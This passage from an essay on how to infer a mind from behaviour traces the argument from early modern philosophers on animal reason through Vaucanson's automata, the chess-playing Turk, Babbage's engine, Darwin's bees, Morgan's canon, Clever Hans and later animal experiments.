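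But the modest premise supports only a probable conclusion, and only if the animal has a body that can do the other task, senses that reveal what the task requires, and some motive for attempting it. Newman includes the first condition in his version of the argument. He also objects that people do not always use their reason when they could. Many competent speakers say nothing until someone speaks to them, and infants do not speak at all.

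How much an animal's failures count against its having reason depends on the test conditions, as some invented figures show. Suppose an animal with reason would cope with an unfamiliar task 70 per cent of the time, and an animal with only special mechanisms 10 per cent of the time. Each failure then favours special mechanisms by 90 to 30, or 3 to 1, and ten independent failures favour them by 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1. But if all ten tasks require hands and the animal has paws, both hypotheses predict that it will fail every time. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the ten failures are not evidence for either hypothesis.

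The animal might also reason about only a few things. A bird might work out where to put the next twig and be unable to work out anything else. It would be just as likely to fail at other tasks as a bird with only special mechanisms, so an observer could not use those failures to distinguish the two. The observer would have to vary the task the bird does well, for example by giving it unfamiliar materials or removing part of the nest.

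Descartes was therefore right, against Montaigne, that excellence does not prove the presence of a mind. Excelling at some tasks while failing at others can be strong evidence that the power behind the excellent work is narrow, but it does not prove that there is no mind.

### Speech as evidence

The argument from speech does not have the same weakness, because it does not depend on a mind being good at everything. Descartes observed that talking takes very little reason, so a creature that cannot do even this seems to have no reason at all, rather than just less of it. He also ruled out a lack of speech organs as the explanation. Magpies and parrots can produce words but do not use them to say what they think, while people born deaf and unable to speak usually invent signs.

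More replied in March 1649 that dogs nod with their tails, beg with little barks, and touch their master's elbow when he has forgotten them at table. Descartes classed all this with the bodily movements that accompany passions. More also pointed out that babies do not speak for months, yet Descartes believed that they have rational souls. Descartes answered that he believed this only because he saw that babies are of the same nature as adults. The answer is reasonable, but it means that silence alone does not show that a creature has no mind, since he judged babies by their nature and not by their behavior.

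Géraud de Cordemoy, a lawyer and follower of Descartes, applied the test to other people in his *Discours physique de la parole* (1668), a study of speech. He knew he had a mind, and asked how he could tell whether the bodies around him that looked like his had minds too. He was persuaded that they did because they answered him with different words that suited what he had said, and told him things he had not thought of. Producing words was not enough, since a rock face that echoes a sentence returns the same words in the same order, and a parrot does not do much more.

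He also described a harder test. He could agree with a few people to give a word a new meaning, so that they would understand him and everyone else would not. This tests whether a speaker can adopt a use of the word that earlier training did not prepare it for. A parrot might have learned the right reply to a common question, but its training could not have covered a meaning that people had only just invented.

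Cordemoy's evidence counts strongly against the speaker being an echo, a parrot or Descartes's machine that cries out when touched. But it supports a mind like his own only because he knew of nothing else that could talk in this way. His argument has the same structure as inferring from a correct product that a person did the multiplication, which was sound when the only alternative was a device that emitted random digits.

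### The dog and the stick

Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant philosopher living in Rotterdam, wrote the most famous survey of the dispute, the article "Rorarius" in his *Historical and Critical Dictionary* (1697, enlarged in 1702). He named it after Girolamo Rorario, a papal envoy who had written in the sixteenth century that animals often use reason better than people do. Bayle thought Descartes's doctrine would be very useful to religion if only people could believe it. He also thought the Aristotelian alternative was unstable.

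One of Bayle's examples is a dog that was beaten for taking meat from a dish and leaves the meat alone the next time its master threatens it with a stick. Aristotelians said that the dog perceives and remembers but does not reason. Bayle replied that it must connect the stick it sees now with the earlier beating and conclude that it had better not touch the meat. If a soul that dies with the body can do this, he saw no way to show that human reasoning needs a different kind of soul rather than the same abilities to a greater degree.

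Followers of Descartes escaped this problem by saying that the dog is a machine, but this created another. If God can build a machine that does everything a dog does, it is hard to see why he could not build one that does everything a person does. Each of us would then have no proof that other people think. Cordemoy took their speech as the proof, but this works only if no machine could talk as they do, which is hard to maintain if God's power is unlimited.

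Leibniz knew Bayle's article well and gave a different account of such a dog. In the *Monadology*, a summary of his philosophy written in 1714, he says that dogs run from a stick because they remember the pain it caused them. One perception brings to mind another that used to accompany it. Such sequences resemble reasoning, but the dog need not understand why sticks hurt. Leibniz added that people are no different in three-quarters of their actions. Astronomers and other people both correctly expect the sun to rise tomorrow, but their expectations have different internal causes. Most people expect it because the sun has always risen, whereas an astronomer expects it because she knows what causes it.

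Leibniz also explained how to tell the two causes apart. In the preface to his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written around 1704 but not published until 1765, he writes that animals expect what happened before to happen again whenever things look similar, and cannot judge whether the same reasons still apply. He thought this was why people catch them in traps so easily. His test is to look for failures at a task the animal usually does well, when the usual signs are present but the usual reason is missing. The objection about paws and lanterns does not apply, because the animal has already shown that it has the body and the motive the task needs.

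Leibniz conceded that people who rely on past experience make the same mistakes, so an animal that fails the test by walking into a trap may be able to reason but not have done so on that occasion. He also held that animals have souls that perceive and remember, so for him, unlike Descartes, a creature that lacked reason could still have a mind and feel pain.

### Hume on learned skill and instinct

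Hume agreed with Leibniz about how dogs learn, but denied that people usually do any better. In "Of the reason of animals", section 1.3.16 of the *Treatise*, a dog judges from its master's tone of voice that he is angry and foresees its punishment. Hume says the dog relies on custom, the habit of expecting what has followed in the past. He had already argued that people's beliefs about causes also come from custom. On this view, even what Leibniz's astronomer knows about the heavens ultimately rests on that habit.

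Hume inferred from animals' outward actions that their inner operations resemble ours, and from this that those operations have similar causes. He then used this conclusion to test theories of the human mind. By this test, a philosopher's explanation of a mental operation is probably wrong if it relies on subtle reasoning and animals, children and ordinary people perform the operation too.

Hume based his argument on animals' ordinary actions, such as a dog's avoiding fire and precipices, rather than on extraordinary ones, such as a bird's choice of a place and materials for its nest. A bird, he remarked, sits on its eggs with as much care as a chemist takes over a delicate experiment. Montaigne would have taken this as his best case, but Hume attributed it to instinct. He argued from the dog because it acts as people do in similar circumstances and has learned to do so in a similar way.

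Hume's *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) has a better example of skill. An old greyhound leaves the tiring part of the chase to younger dogs and places itself where it will meet the hare when the hare doubles back. Because this skill appears only after years of hunting and is not complete at birth, it probably comes from experience, as a huntsman's does. This inference does not require the greyhound to hunt better than a person.

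Descartes could have accepted Hume's example of the greyhound, since his own whipped dog also learned from experience, and he thought that learning was mechanical. Hume's argument does not rule out a mechanical explanation. He called reason a "wonderful and unintelligible instinct in our souls", and in the *Enquiry* he described reasoning from experience as a sort of mechanical power that works in us without our knowing it. He claimed that dogs and people share a cause in the form of a procedure, in which repetition produces expectation, but he did not say what material carries it out. His argument also covers only beliefs about matters of fact, so it gives no reason to think that a greyhound could follow a proof in geometry.

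### La Mettrie's human machine

The physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie drew the conclusion that Bayle had warned about. His *L'Homme machine* ("Man a Machine"), published anonymously in Leiden at the end of 1747 but dated 1748, praised Descartes for showing that animals are machines and declared that people are machines too. His main evidence was that fever, hunger, opium and brain injuries change how people think, which he took to show that thinking is something the body does. But this evidence shows only that thought depends on the body, as a violinist's playing depends on the violin, and someone who believed in a separate soul could accept that.

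La Mettrie attacked both of Descartes's tests. He suspected that apes lacked speech only because nobody had taught them properly, and proposed to train one by the method that Johann Conrad Amman, a Swiss doctor, used with deaf pupils. He had not tested this prediction. He also thought a talking machine was no longer impossible, now that Jacques de Vaucanson had built a mechanical flute player.

La Mettrie observed that people's abilities are uneven too. He wrote that a baby at the edge of a precipice will fall over while a young animal will not, and that the baby will drown where the animal swims to safety. He believed that creatures lose instinct as they gain intelligence. If so, a being with a powerful mind should do worse than simpler animals at some tasks. Descartes had expected the opposite, but the example of the baby fits La Mettrie's view better.

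La Mettrie compared an ape to an ordinary watch, and a human being to Christiaan Huygens's planetary clock, which showed the motions of the planets and needed more wheels and springs. Descartes had concluded from clocks, which keep time better than we do, that such work needs no reason. La Mettrie thought that reason was itself the work of a more complicated machine. If he was right, a swallow could be a machine and still reason, so an investigator would still have to find out what kind of machine it is.

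## Musical automata, the chess-playing Turk and calculating engines, 1738–1836

The flute player that La Mettrie admired was a life-sized figure that Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited in Paris in 1738. It played twelve tunes on a real flute. Many earlier musical figures had only pretended to play while a music box or a small organ made the sound. Vaucanson's figure blew into its flute, so its audience could reasonably ask whether it played the way a person does.

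### The flute player and the duck

Smithsonian Magazine's *This Eighteenth-Century Robot Actually Used Breathing to Play the Flute* describes Vaucanson's flute player as having lips, a metal tongue and nine bellows that fed three pipes. The bellows supplied air at three strengths, the lips changed shape and moved in and out, and the tongue controlled the airflow. Vaucanson had trouble with the wooden fingers until he covered them with a soft, skin-like material. Pins on a revolving cylinder tripped the levers for all these parts at the right moments, "leaving physics to do the rest" (Acoustics Today, 2019).

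In its eulogy of Vaucanson, the Académie des Sciences praised him for copying nature's means as well as its effects. The praise is accurate about how the automaton produced its tone. Air from its lips set the air in the flute vibrating, and its fingers changed the pitch by covering holes, as a person's do. But a flautist also decides which note to play next, whereas the automaton's notes were determined by its pins. If a cold room made the flute go flat, a flautist would hear it and adjust her lips, but the automaton could not hear itself and would keep playing flat. It also could not learn a thirteenth tune as a flautist could, because somebody would have to set new pins.

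The musical judgement belonged to whoever placed the pins, much as Aquinas thought the order in a clock's movement belonged to its maker. Marie-Dominique-Joseph Engramelle, who published a treatise on pinning cylinders in 1775, saw this as an advantage. *‘It Would Be Without Error’* (Cypess, 2017) reports that he promised composers that cylinders would carry the composers' own way of playing to future generations, so that listeners would no longer need unreliable performers.

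It is unclear whether the automaton outperformed people. Linda Hall Library's *Jacques de Vaucanson* says that it played better than most people. But the American Physical Society reports that the court flautist Johann Joachim Quantz found its playing shrill, and suggests that its lips did not move freely enough. It may have been better than most people at hitting the right notes but worse than a good flautist at making them sound pleasant.

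Some later automata matched or outperformed people for reasons that had nothing to do with musicianship. A Victorian article on Dickens Journals Online, an archive of the magazines that Charles Dickens edited, discusses a mechanical trumpeter built by Johann Maelzel, a German inventor and showman. Its tone was supposedly fuller than a human player's because its air was dry and a person's breath is moist. Another article in the archive describes a mechanical lady that played eighteen tunes on the piano. It pressed the white keys with its fingers but produced the sharps and flats with foot pedals, which a listener in the next room would have had no reason to suspect.

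Building an automaton could also reveal how people do something. Vaucanson's second musician played a pipe with one hand and a drum with the other. Such a pipe has only three holes, so the player gets many of the notes by blowing harder or more softly. Dickens Journals Online gives the range of wind pressure as one ounce to 56 pounds. *The Defecating Duck, Or, The Ambiguous Origins of Artificial Life* (Riskin, 2003) treats Vaucanson's machines as experiments that taught him about living bodies as he tried to reproduce their workings.

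The duck in her title was the most famous of them. It flapped its wings, quacked, ate grain and, after a pause, excreted. In *An account of the mechanism of an automaton* (1742), the English edition of his memoir, Vaucanson advertised it as "eating, drinking, macerating the food, and voiding excrements". In a letter quoted in *The Popular Appeal of Automata*, he claimed to have exactly imitated the working of all the parts needed for these actions. He did not claim that the duck got any nourishment from its food.

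Riskin reports that in 1783 an observer noticed that the grain went no further than the bottom of the tube in the duck's throat. Real digestion would also have taken longer than the pause between swallowing and excreting. He concluded that the excrement was unrelated to the food and had been loaded into the duck's tail before each show. The wings, by contrast, copied a real duck's almost bone for bone. So one part of the machine reproduced how the body works and another reproduced only its effect, and the audience could not tell which was which by watching the duck.

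A spectator could have exposed the trick by feeding Vaucanson's duck grain dyed blue, or no grain at all. Looking inside was less helpful. He left the mechanism uncovered to convince people there was no trickery, but the real machinery they saw drove the wings and neck, and they assumed something similar was happening in the stomach.

A 1778 volume of the Encyclopaedia Britannica's second edition treated the duck's digestion as genuine. It also supported an ancient story about a flying wooden pigeon by citing two modern machines, Vaucanson's flute player and a chess player that Wolfgang von Kempelen had built in Vienna.

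### A person in the cabinet

Kempelen built his chess player for the Empress Maria Theresa in 1769. It was a wooden figure in Turkish dress, seated behind a large box on castors with a chessboard on top. Before a game the exhibitor opened the doors of the box to show the clockwork, and then the Turk, as people called it, played whoever came forward. Ashford (2017), in *The Mechanical Turk*, repeats the stories that it beat Benjamin Franklin and Napoleon. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed calculating engines, lost to it in London in 1820.

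A strong chess player sat inside the box. As the exhibitor opened the doors one after another, the player slid on a movable seat to stay out of view. Magnets in the chessmen moved small pieces of metal on the underside of the board, so he could see his opponent's moves. He worked out his reply on a board of his own and moved the figure's arm with a system of levers.

The Turk's skill at chess therefore had the same cause as a person's, because a person was playing. Anyone who reasoned that chess takes a mind, and so there must be a mind in the box, would have been right. This was good reasoning in the eighteenth century, when nobody had a machine that could play chess. The most likely alternative to a hidden person was that the exhibitor used some trick to control the figure from outside, which would also have involved a person. Cordemoy had inferred minds from speech on similar grounds.

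Many clever people believed that the Turk was a machine. They knew that clockwork could play the flute, and may have thought chess was only a further step. They were wrong to rely on the resemblance between the two performances, because the flute player repeated the same movements each time, while the Turk had to answer moves that its builder could not have foreseen.

### Why Poe thought that a machine would always win

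Maelzel bought the Turk after Kempelen's death and took it to the United States. Edgar Allan Poe, then a young editor in Virginia, saw it several times and published an essay about it in the Southern Literary Messenger in April 1836. He correctly argued that a man was inside, but he got some details wrong. For instance, he thought that mirrors in the figure's trunk made the machinery look more extensive than it was.

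Poe's best evidence came from something like an experiment. About two seconds before the Turk moved its arm, the cloth over its left shoulder moved slightly. Poe told the reader to make a move, wait for that motion, and then quickly take the move back. The arm would stay where it was. Maelzel normally copied the opponent's moves onto the Turk's own board, but in this test he had his back turned and had not copied the withdrawal, so something other than Maelzel was following the opponent's board. Poe said that it must be a mind. The test showed only that information about the opponent's board was reaching whatever controlled the arm, but in 1836 a hidden person was by far the most likely explanation.

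He also noticed that the Turk shook its head and rolled its eyes when its next move was obvious, and never when the position was difficult. An inventor who wanted a machine to seem thoughtful would have done the opposite. But a man in the box would have time to work the head and eyes when the move was easy, and would be too busy when it was hard. This is better evidence of how the Turk worked than the quality of its chess, because the two explanations predict opposite patterns.

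Poe had also learned that a man named Schlumberger travelled with Maelzel and had no obvious job except to help with the packing. When Schlumberger fell ill in Richmond, Maelzel stopped showing the chess player. Comparing the times when Schlumberger was well and ill is roughly Mill's Method of Difference, although nobody had arranged the comparison and other things may have changed that week.

His most quoted argument concerns the games that the Turk lost. It goes as follows:

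1. If a machine can play chess at all, its inventor has found a principle by which machinery can play.
2. Extending that principle would enable the machine to win one game, and extending it further would enable it to win every game.
3. An inventor who could perfect the machine would not leave it imperfect.
4. So if the Turk were a pure machine, "it would always win".
5. The Turk sometimes loses.
6. Therefore it is not a pure machine.

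The argument is valid and its conclusion is true, but the fourth step is false because two copies of the same machine could play each other, and at most one could win. Poe could reply that he meant games against people, but a person might play well enough to draw.

The first problem is in the second step. The principle that would give perfect play is to trace every possible continuation to the end of the game and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. But there are far too many continuations for any machine to follow. A builder has to use a rule that needs less calculation, such as counting the value of the pieces a few moves ahead, and refining that rule won't necessarily lead to perfect play, however far it is taken.

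A machine can also follow a very bad rule. A machine that lists its legal moves in alphabetical order and always plays the first would never break its rule, but nearly everyone would beat it. Poe seems to have confused carrying out a procedure without error with winning. A machine in good order makes no slips, but whether it wins at chess depends on the procedure. In multiplication, the school method always gives the right answer when carried out without slips, but chess players have no such method.

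The first chess programs, which came long after Poe, played imperfectly. Ashford quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who expected a machine to play a "tolerable game", and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who hoped for chess "not so manifestly bad as to be ridiculous". Wiener thought an expert would soon learn to beat such a machine every time, because it would respond the same way whenever the same position came up. On his account, losing repeatedly in the same way would be a sign of machinery. One of the Turk's opponents could have tested for this by replaying, move for move, a game the Turk had lost.

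Poe's third step is no stronger. Inventors regularly leave machines imperfect, often because they run out of money. Babbage was in this position when Poe wrote.

Poe compared the hypothesis that a person was playing the Turk's games with the hypothesis that a perfect machine was. A perfect machine would never lose to a weaker player, so a single such loss would rule it out. But a mediocre machine might lose as often as a person does, in which case the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses would be 1 and a loss would favor neither. Poe knew of no real chess machine, so he had no grounds for assuming that one would play perfectly.

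Poe made a similar assumption about time. The Turk took longer over some moves than others, and he thought a pure machine would have moved at regular intervals, as clockwork usually does. But a device that examined every available reply would take longer when there were more replies, just as one that uses the school method takes longer with larger numbers.

Poe also tried to prove that no machine could play chess. In algebra, he wrote, each step follows inevitably from the one before, but in chess no move follows necessarily from the last, and the opponent's free choices would upset any fixed sequence. This is a good objection to a machine like the flute player, whose pins fix the whole tune in advance, but it does not apply to a machine with a rule for replying to any position, because such a rule works without predicting the opponent's moves. Babbage later argued that an automaton could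 play any game of skill, and sketched one for noughts and crosses.

### Making tables by addition

Poe accepted that a machine could calculate. In a passage reprinted in *E. A. Poe and the Turk*, he marvelled that Babbage's engine could compute and print tables "without the slightest intervention of the intellect of man". But he ranked the engine, whose method is simple enough to follow with a pencil, well below a chess-playing machine, if one existed.

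Babbage liked to demonstrate it with the formula x² + x + 41. A person can work out each value by squaring, but it is easier to add differences. The table below gives the first few values, the differences between successive values, and the differences between those differences.

| x | x² + x + 41 | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
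| 3 | 53 | 8 | |
| 4 | 61 | | |

The second difference is always 2. The table continues by adding 2 to the last first difference, which gives 10, and then adding 10 to the last value, which gives 71. The next two values are 71 + 12 = 83 and 83 + 14 = 97. A clerk could do this by addition alone, without knowing the formula. The first forty values are all prime, so the clerk could write down forty primes in a row without knowing what a prime number is.

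The method works because raising x by 1 increases the formula's value by (x + 1)² + (x + 1) − x² − x, or 2x + 2, which itself grows by 2 each time. In general, taking differences lowers the highest power in such a formula by one, so a formula whose highest power is x³ has a constant third difference. Logarithms and sines are not formulas of this kind, but a suitable formula comes very close to them over a short stretch of a table. A mathematician has to choose the formula, work out the starting numbers, and decide how far the table can run before the error becomes too large, but the additions do not require one.

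Gaspard de Prony, a French engineer, organised a workforce on this basis in the 1790s. The revolutionary government wanted new tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions to go with its decimal measures, and the job was too large for a few experts. De Prony had read Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker does one small part of the work, and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. Babbage described the arrangement in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight competent calculators turned these into starting numbers and instructions. Between sixty and eighty others then filled in the tables by adding and subtracting.

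Babbage wrote that nine-tenths of this last group knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more. His account was secondhand, and the difference may partly reflect how much practice each worker had. But if it is true, the workers who performed better had less of the knowledge that the finished tables seem to show. Someone who judged the workers by a page of accurate logarithms would have credited them with the mathematicians' skill.

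Babbage's Difference Engine did the work of the third group. It stored each number on a column of wheels marked from 0 to 9, with one wheel for each digit. For the table above, the operator sets three columns to the value 41, the first difference 2 and the second difference 2. A turn of the handle adds the first difference to the value, making 43, and the second difference to the first, making 4. To carry, a lever moves the next wheel on by one when a wheel passes from 9 to 0. A small model that Babbage finished in 1822 produced the first thirty values of the formula, 82 digits in all, in two and a half minutes.

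Babbage never finished the full engine, only some of its parts. His engineer assembled a working section in 1832, but the two men quarrelled over money and construction stopped the following year. The machine that Poe described as printing its results therefore did not exist. The design was sound, however, and the calculating part of Babbage's later Difference Engine No. 2 worked when the Science Museum in London built it in 1991.

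The engine worked without a person inside, unlike the Turk, and carried out the process it appeared to, unlike the duck's stomach. It followed the same procedure as de Prony's workers and could make the same mistakes. If a worker reaches 61, adds 11 instead of 10 and carries on from the wrong difference, the next values are 72, 85 and 100, which are too large by 1, 2 and 3. An engine whose first-difference wheel slipped forward by one tooth at that point would give the same three wrong numbers.

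The engine was made of brass and steel, but it followed the same procedure as the workers, so at that level their performance had the same cause. The mathematicians had used their skill to choose the formula and the starting numbers before the calculation began, and neither the engine nor the workers shared the cause of that skill. The workers had minds of their own, but the tables would have been just as good if they had spent the day thinking about something else.

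## Instinct, natural selection and experiments on animals, from 1779

Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, three years after his death, applies the argument from excellence to the whole world. One of its speakers, Cleanthes, describes nature as a great machine made of countless smaller machines, whose parts fit together with astonishing accuracy. He says that the fit of means to ends in nature resembles, "though it much exceeds", the fit in things people make. Since the effects are alike, he concludes that the causes are alike too, and that nature's author has a mind somewhat like ours but with much larger faculties.

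Montaigne had used a similar argument to place reason inside the animal. Cleanthes, like Aquinas, places it in the maker instead.

Philo, the sceptic of the dialogue, replies that such an argument is only as strong as the resemblance it starts from. Someone who has seen blood circulate in one person can be sure that it circulates in another. Seeing it circulate in frogs and fishes gives a strong presumption that it does so in people. But he says that those who inferred from animals that sap circulates in plants turned out to be wrong. Cleanthes's claim that nature far surpasses human work therefore weakens his own case, because every way it surpasses our work is also a way it differs from it.

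Philo also denies that order alone proves design. We infer an architect from a house because we have seen architects build houses and have never seen stone and mortar arrange themselves into one. Without such experience, he argues, we could just as easily suppose that matter has a source of order within itself. Nobody knows why ideas fall into order in a mind either. Thought is one cause among many in nature, along with heat, cold, attraction and repulsion, and he asks why "this little agitation of the brain" should be the model for all the rest.

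Later in the book Philo imagines a fine ship built by a dull carpenter, who copied a design that others had improved over many generations by trial and error. Someone who admired the ship would wrongly credit him with great ingenuity. This is a better counterexample than the clock, which had a clever clockmaker, because the ship may never have had a designer who understood all of it.

But Philo could not say what else had produced the order in living things, so nobody could work out how probable that order would be without a designer. *Teleonomy*, an article on the idea of purpose in biology, recounts that the clergyman William Paley later argued that an intelligent creator was necessary because no other cause was sufficient. Charles Darwin proposed another cause and tested part of his proposal on bees.

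### How bees build without geometry

A honeycomb has two layers of cells, back to back. Each cell is a six-sided tube that ends in a shallow pyramid of three diamond-shaped faces, each shared with a cell in the other layer. In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin reported that mathematicians considered this the shape that holds the most honey for the least wax. He wrote that a skilled workman with proper tools would find such cells very hard to make, yet a crowd of bees makes them in the dark.

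Darwin began by comparing the hive bee with its relatives. Bumblebees store honey in old cocoons and in irregular rounded cells. A Mexican bee, *Melipona domestica*, makes nearly spherical cells so close together that they would overlap if it completed the spheres. Instead it builds a flat wall wherever two would meet. Where a cell meets three others, the three walls form a rough pyramid, rather like the base of a hive bee's cell.

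Darwin realised that a bee could turn this arrangement into a perfect comb by making its spheres equal and spacing them regularly, and the Cambridge geometer William Miller confirmed it. In the regular arrangement, the centres of the spheres lie in two parallel layers, and each centre is the same distance from its six neighbours in its own layer and the three nearest centres in the other. Two equal spheres that overlap meet in a flat plane halfway between their centres, so the six neighbours in the same layer give a cell six equal sides, and the three in the other layer give the three rhombs of its base. The distance between centres must be at most √2, or about 1.414, times the radius of a sphere. At that distance the spheres just reach the farthest corners of the base, so flat walls can replace all the curved surface there.

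All the angles match those in a real comb, although no step of the procedure involves measuring an angle. Each bee has to hollow out a sphere, stand at the right distance from its neighbours, and leave or build a flat wall where two hollows would meet. Darwin thought judging the distance was the hardest part to explain, but pointed out that *Melipona* already judges it well enough to make its spheres overlap.

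To test the idea, Darwin put a thick strip of wax between two combs. The bees dug small round pits and widened them into shallow basins. By the time the basins were about as wide as an ordinary cell, their rims had met, and the bees stopped digging and built flat walls along the lines where the basins met. These cells had smooth, rounded bottoms, because the strip was too thick for bees on the other side to affect them. A bee trying to make a pyramid could have carved one in thick wax, so the rounded bottoms are evidence that the pyramid normally results from bees digging on both sides.

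When Darwin used a thin ridge of wax instead, bees dug into it from both sides and stopped before breaking through. They left small flat plates roughly where the imaginary spheres would have met. In ordinary combs he found unfinished rhombs that bulged towards one side, apparently because the bees on the other side had dug faster. The proposed procedure would produce such mistakes.

No single bee seemed to be in charge of a cell, either. Darwin painted the edges of one with red wax, and the bees spread the colour in tiny specks over the growing edges around it. He also saw them tear down a cell and rebuild it in several ways where two pieces of comb met at an awkward angle, sometimes returning to a shape they had rejected. This rebuilding suggests that the work is less rigid than Aquinas supposed, though it does not show that the bees know any geometry.

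Natural selection explains how bees could have evolved to build this way. A hive eats twelve to fifteen pounds of sugar for every pound of wax it makes, and needs a large store of honey to survive the winter. A humble-bee that built two cells close enough to share a wall would save a little wax, and a more regular comb would save more. Swarms that wasted less honey would do better and pass on their instincts, so every step towards the finished comb could be useful in itself. Darwin believed that selection could go no further because the comb was "absolutely perfect in economising wax", but in 1964 the mathematician László Fejes Tóth described a cell base that would use very slightly less.

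Natural selection explains why bees have the instincts that lead them to build comb. It is not the internal cause of their skill, just as an engineer's reasoning is not part of what happens inside a calculator. An origin in natural selection also does not show that a creature has no mind, since on Darwin's theory human reason has the same origin.

### Beverley's complaint

Some readers found the theory absurd for this reason. In *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species* (1867), Robert Mackenzie Beverley complained that Darwin had made "Absolute Ignorance" the craftsman. On Darwin's theory, he objected, someone who wants a perfect and beautiful machine does not need "to know how to make it". The philosopher Dennett (2009) cites the passage under the name MacKenzie in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*.

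Dennett had already quoted this passage in *Evolution as Algorithm* (1995) and replied "Exactly!" He thinks Beverley understood the theory and was wrong only to find it absurd. To refute the theory, Beverley would have had to show that good design requires knowledge, and Darwin's account of the comb gives a detailed reason to doubt that it does.

Dennett distinguishes the reasons for a behaviour from anyone's knowledge of them. A newly hatched cuckoo gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest. That is a good reason to push them out, but the chick need not understand it. Dennett compares this with calculation, which people can do perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is, as de Prony's workers nearly did.

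He calls such cases "competence without comprehension", but he does not think the two are always separate. As a creature's competence grows, he writes, the claim that it comprehends nothing becomes less convincing. He also observes that people often credit clever animals with too much understanding and then, in reaction, with too little.

### Romanes, Morgan and the simpler explanation

George Romanes, a younger friend of Darwin's, set out a method for the more generous view in *Animal Intelligence* (1882). He knew which thoughts and feelings went with his own actions, and when an animal acted in a similar way, he inferred that it had similar thoughts and feelings. He accepted that the inference was less secure for animals less like people, but thought the only alternative was to say nothing about animal minds at all. He looked for learning, a change in an animal's behaviour as a result of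 its own experience, as a sign of mind.

The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan worried that this method made it too easy to find human thoughts in animals. His fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by putting his head between the railings and lifting the latch. Morgan had watched him learn to do this. Tony used to push his head through the railings to look at the road, and one day he happened to do it under the latch and the gate swung open. Over many repetitions he became quicker at finding the right place. A visitor who hadn't seen him learn might have thought that he understood how latches work.

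In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Morgan proposed that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. This rule became known as Morgan's canon. In Tony's case the lower faculty is learning from lucky accidents. A later edition added that the rule allows the higher explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

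Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, points out that Morgan meant his canon to counteract the simplest hypothesis, which Morgan took to be that animals are just like us. People often defend the canon as a preference for simple explanations, but Morgan tried to justify it from the theory of evolution. Sober, a philosopher of biology, finds Morgan's argument unsuccessful.

Sober also observes that the canon protects against only one kind of mistake. Suppose a hundred species show some behaviour, and sixty produce it by the higher faculty and forty by the lower. Someone who always infers the lower faculty will never overrate the forty, but will underrate all sixty. Someone who always infers the higher faculty will never underrate the sixty, but will overrate all forty. Avoiding one kind of mistake is therefore not enough to justify either rule.

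The canon does justify refusing to treat an action as evidence for the higher faculty when the lower one would make the action just as likely. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the opened gate is not evidence either way about whether Tony understood it. To conclude that he did not, Morgan needed what he had seen of how Tony learned, or a further test, such as a gate with a latch that the dog had to press down.

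### A horse, a chimpanzee and some pigeons

The most famous test of this kind involved Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him. Hans often answered correctly even when strangers questioned him and von Osten was away, which ruled out the obvious explanation that von Osten was secretly giving him signals. A committee that investigated in 1904 found no trickery.

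Oskar Pfungst, a psychologist who published his results in 1907, tested the horse Hans with questioners who knew the answer and questioners who did not. In one test, two people each whispered a number in Hans's ear, so neither knew the sum. Hans nearly always answered correctly when the questioner knew the answer and nearly always failed otherwise. He also failed when he could not see the questioner.

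Pfungst then watched the people. After asking a question, they leaned forward very slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, their heads rose a little, and he stopped. They did not know they were making these movements. By making them on purpose, Pfungst could get Hans to tap without asking him anything. He also took the horse's place in the laboratory, and could tell what number a person was thinking of in much the same way.

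A horse that could add and a horse that watched heads would both have succeeded when the questioner knew the answer, but only the first would have succeeded when the questioner did not. Hans's failures with uninformed questioners therefore count heavily against arithmetic as the cause of his earlier answers. They do not show that no horse can count or explain how Hans learned to respond to such small movements, although he probably learned because he got food for correct answers. Hans surpassed people at seeing these movements, which a whole committee had missed, but his audience admired him for arithmetic.

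The chimpanzee Ayumu outperformed people at a memory task without anyone giving him the answers. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa described the task in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007). Several numerals appeared briefly at scattered places on a touchscreen before white squares covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numbers. As the researchers shortened the display to a fraction of a second, university students made many more mistakes, but Ayumu's accuracy hardly changed.

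At the shortest setting, the numerals appeared too briefly for Ayumu or the students to look from one to the next. Inoue and Matsuzawa suggested that young chimpanzees may hold a detailed image of a scene in memory, as a few children seem to do. But Ayumu had practised for far longer than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) found that people became about as accurate as Ayumu after extensive practice. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) also found that practice removed Ayumu's apparent advantage.

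These later experiments undermine the conclusion that chimpanzees have better memories than people for this kind of display, but they do not show how either species does the task. Ayumu might keep a picture of the whole screen, while a practised person quickly turns the numerals into a path for the finger. Equal accuracy would not reveal such a difference, but their errors might. If Ayumu tended to confuse numerals close together on the screen, and people tended to confuse numerals close in value, they would probably be using different methods.

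Richard Levenson and colleagues (2015) trained pigeons to classify microscope images of breast tissue as benign or cancerous, a task that takes people years to learn. The birds answered by pecking one of two coloured buttons and got food for correct answers. They learned to do this well, including on images they had never seen. Pooling the choices of several birds gave better results than relying on one.

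Testing the pigeons on unfamiliar images was essential because pigeons can memorise large numbers of pictures. In another part of the study, the birds learned to classify suspicious masses in the mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) they were trained on, but could not classify new ones. Memorisation cannot explain their success with new tissue slides, so they had most likely picked up visual features that distinguish the two kinds of tissue.

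It is unclear whether pathologists use these same features. If they do, the same cause may explain how both the birds and the pathologists sort the images by sight. A pathologist also knows what cancer is and what it will do to the patient, which the experiment did not require the birds to know. The birds also did not discover which tissue was dangerous, because people had already labelled every image for which they received food.

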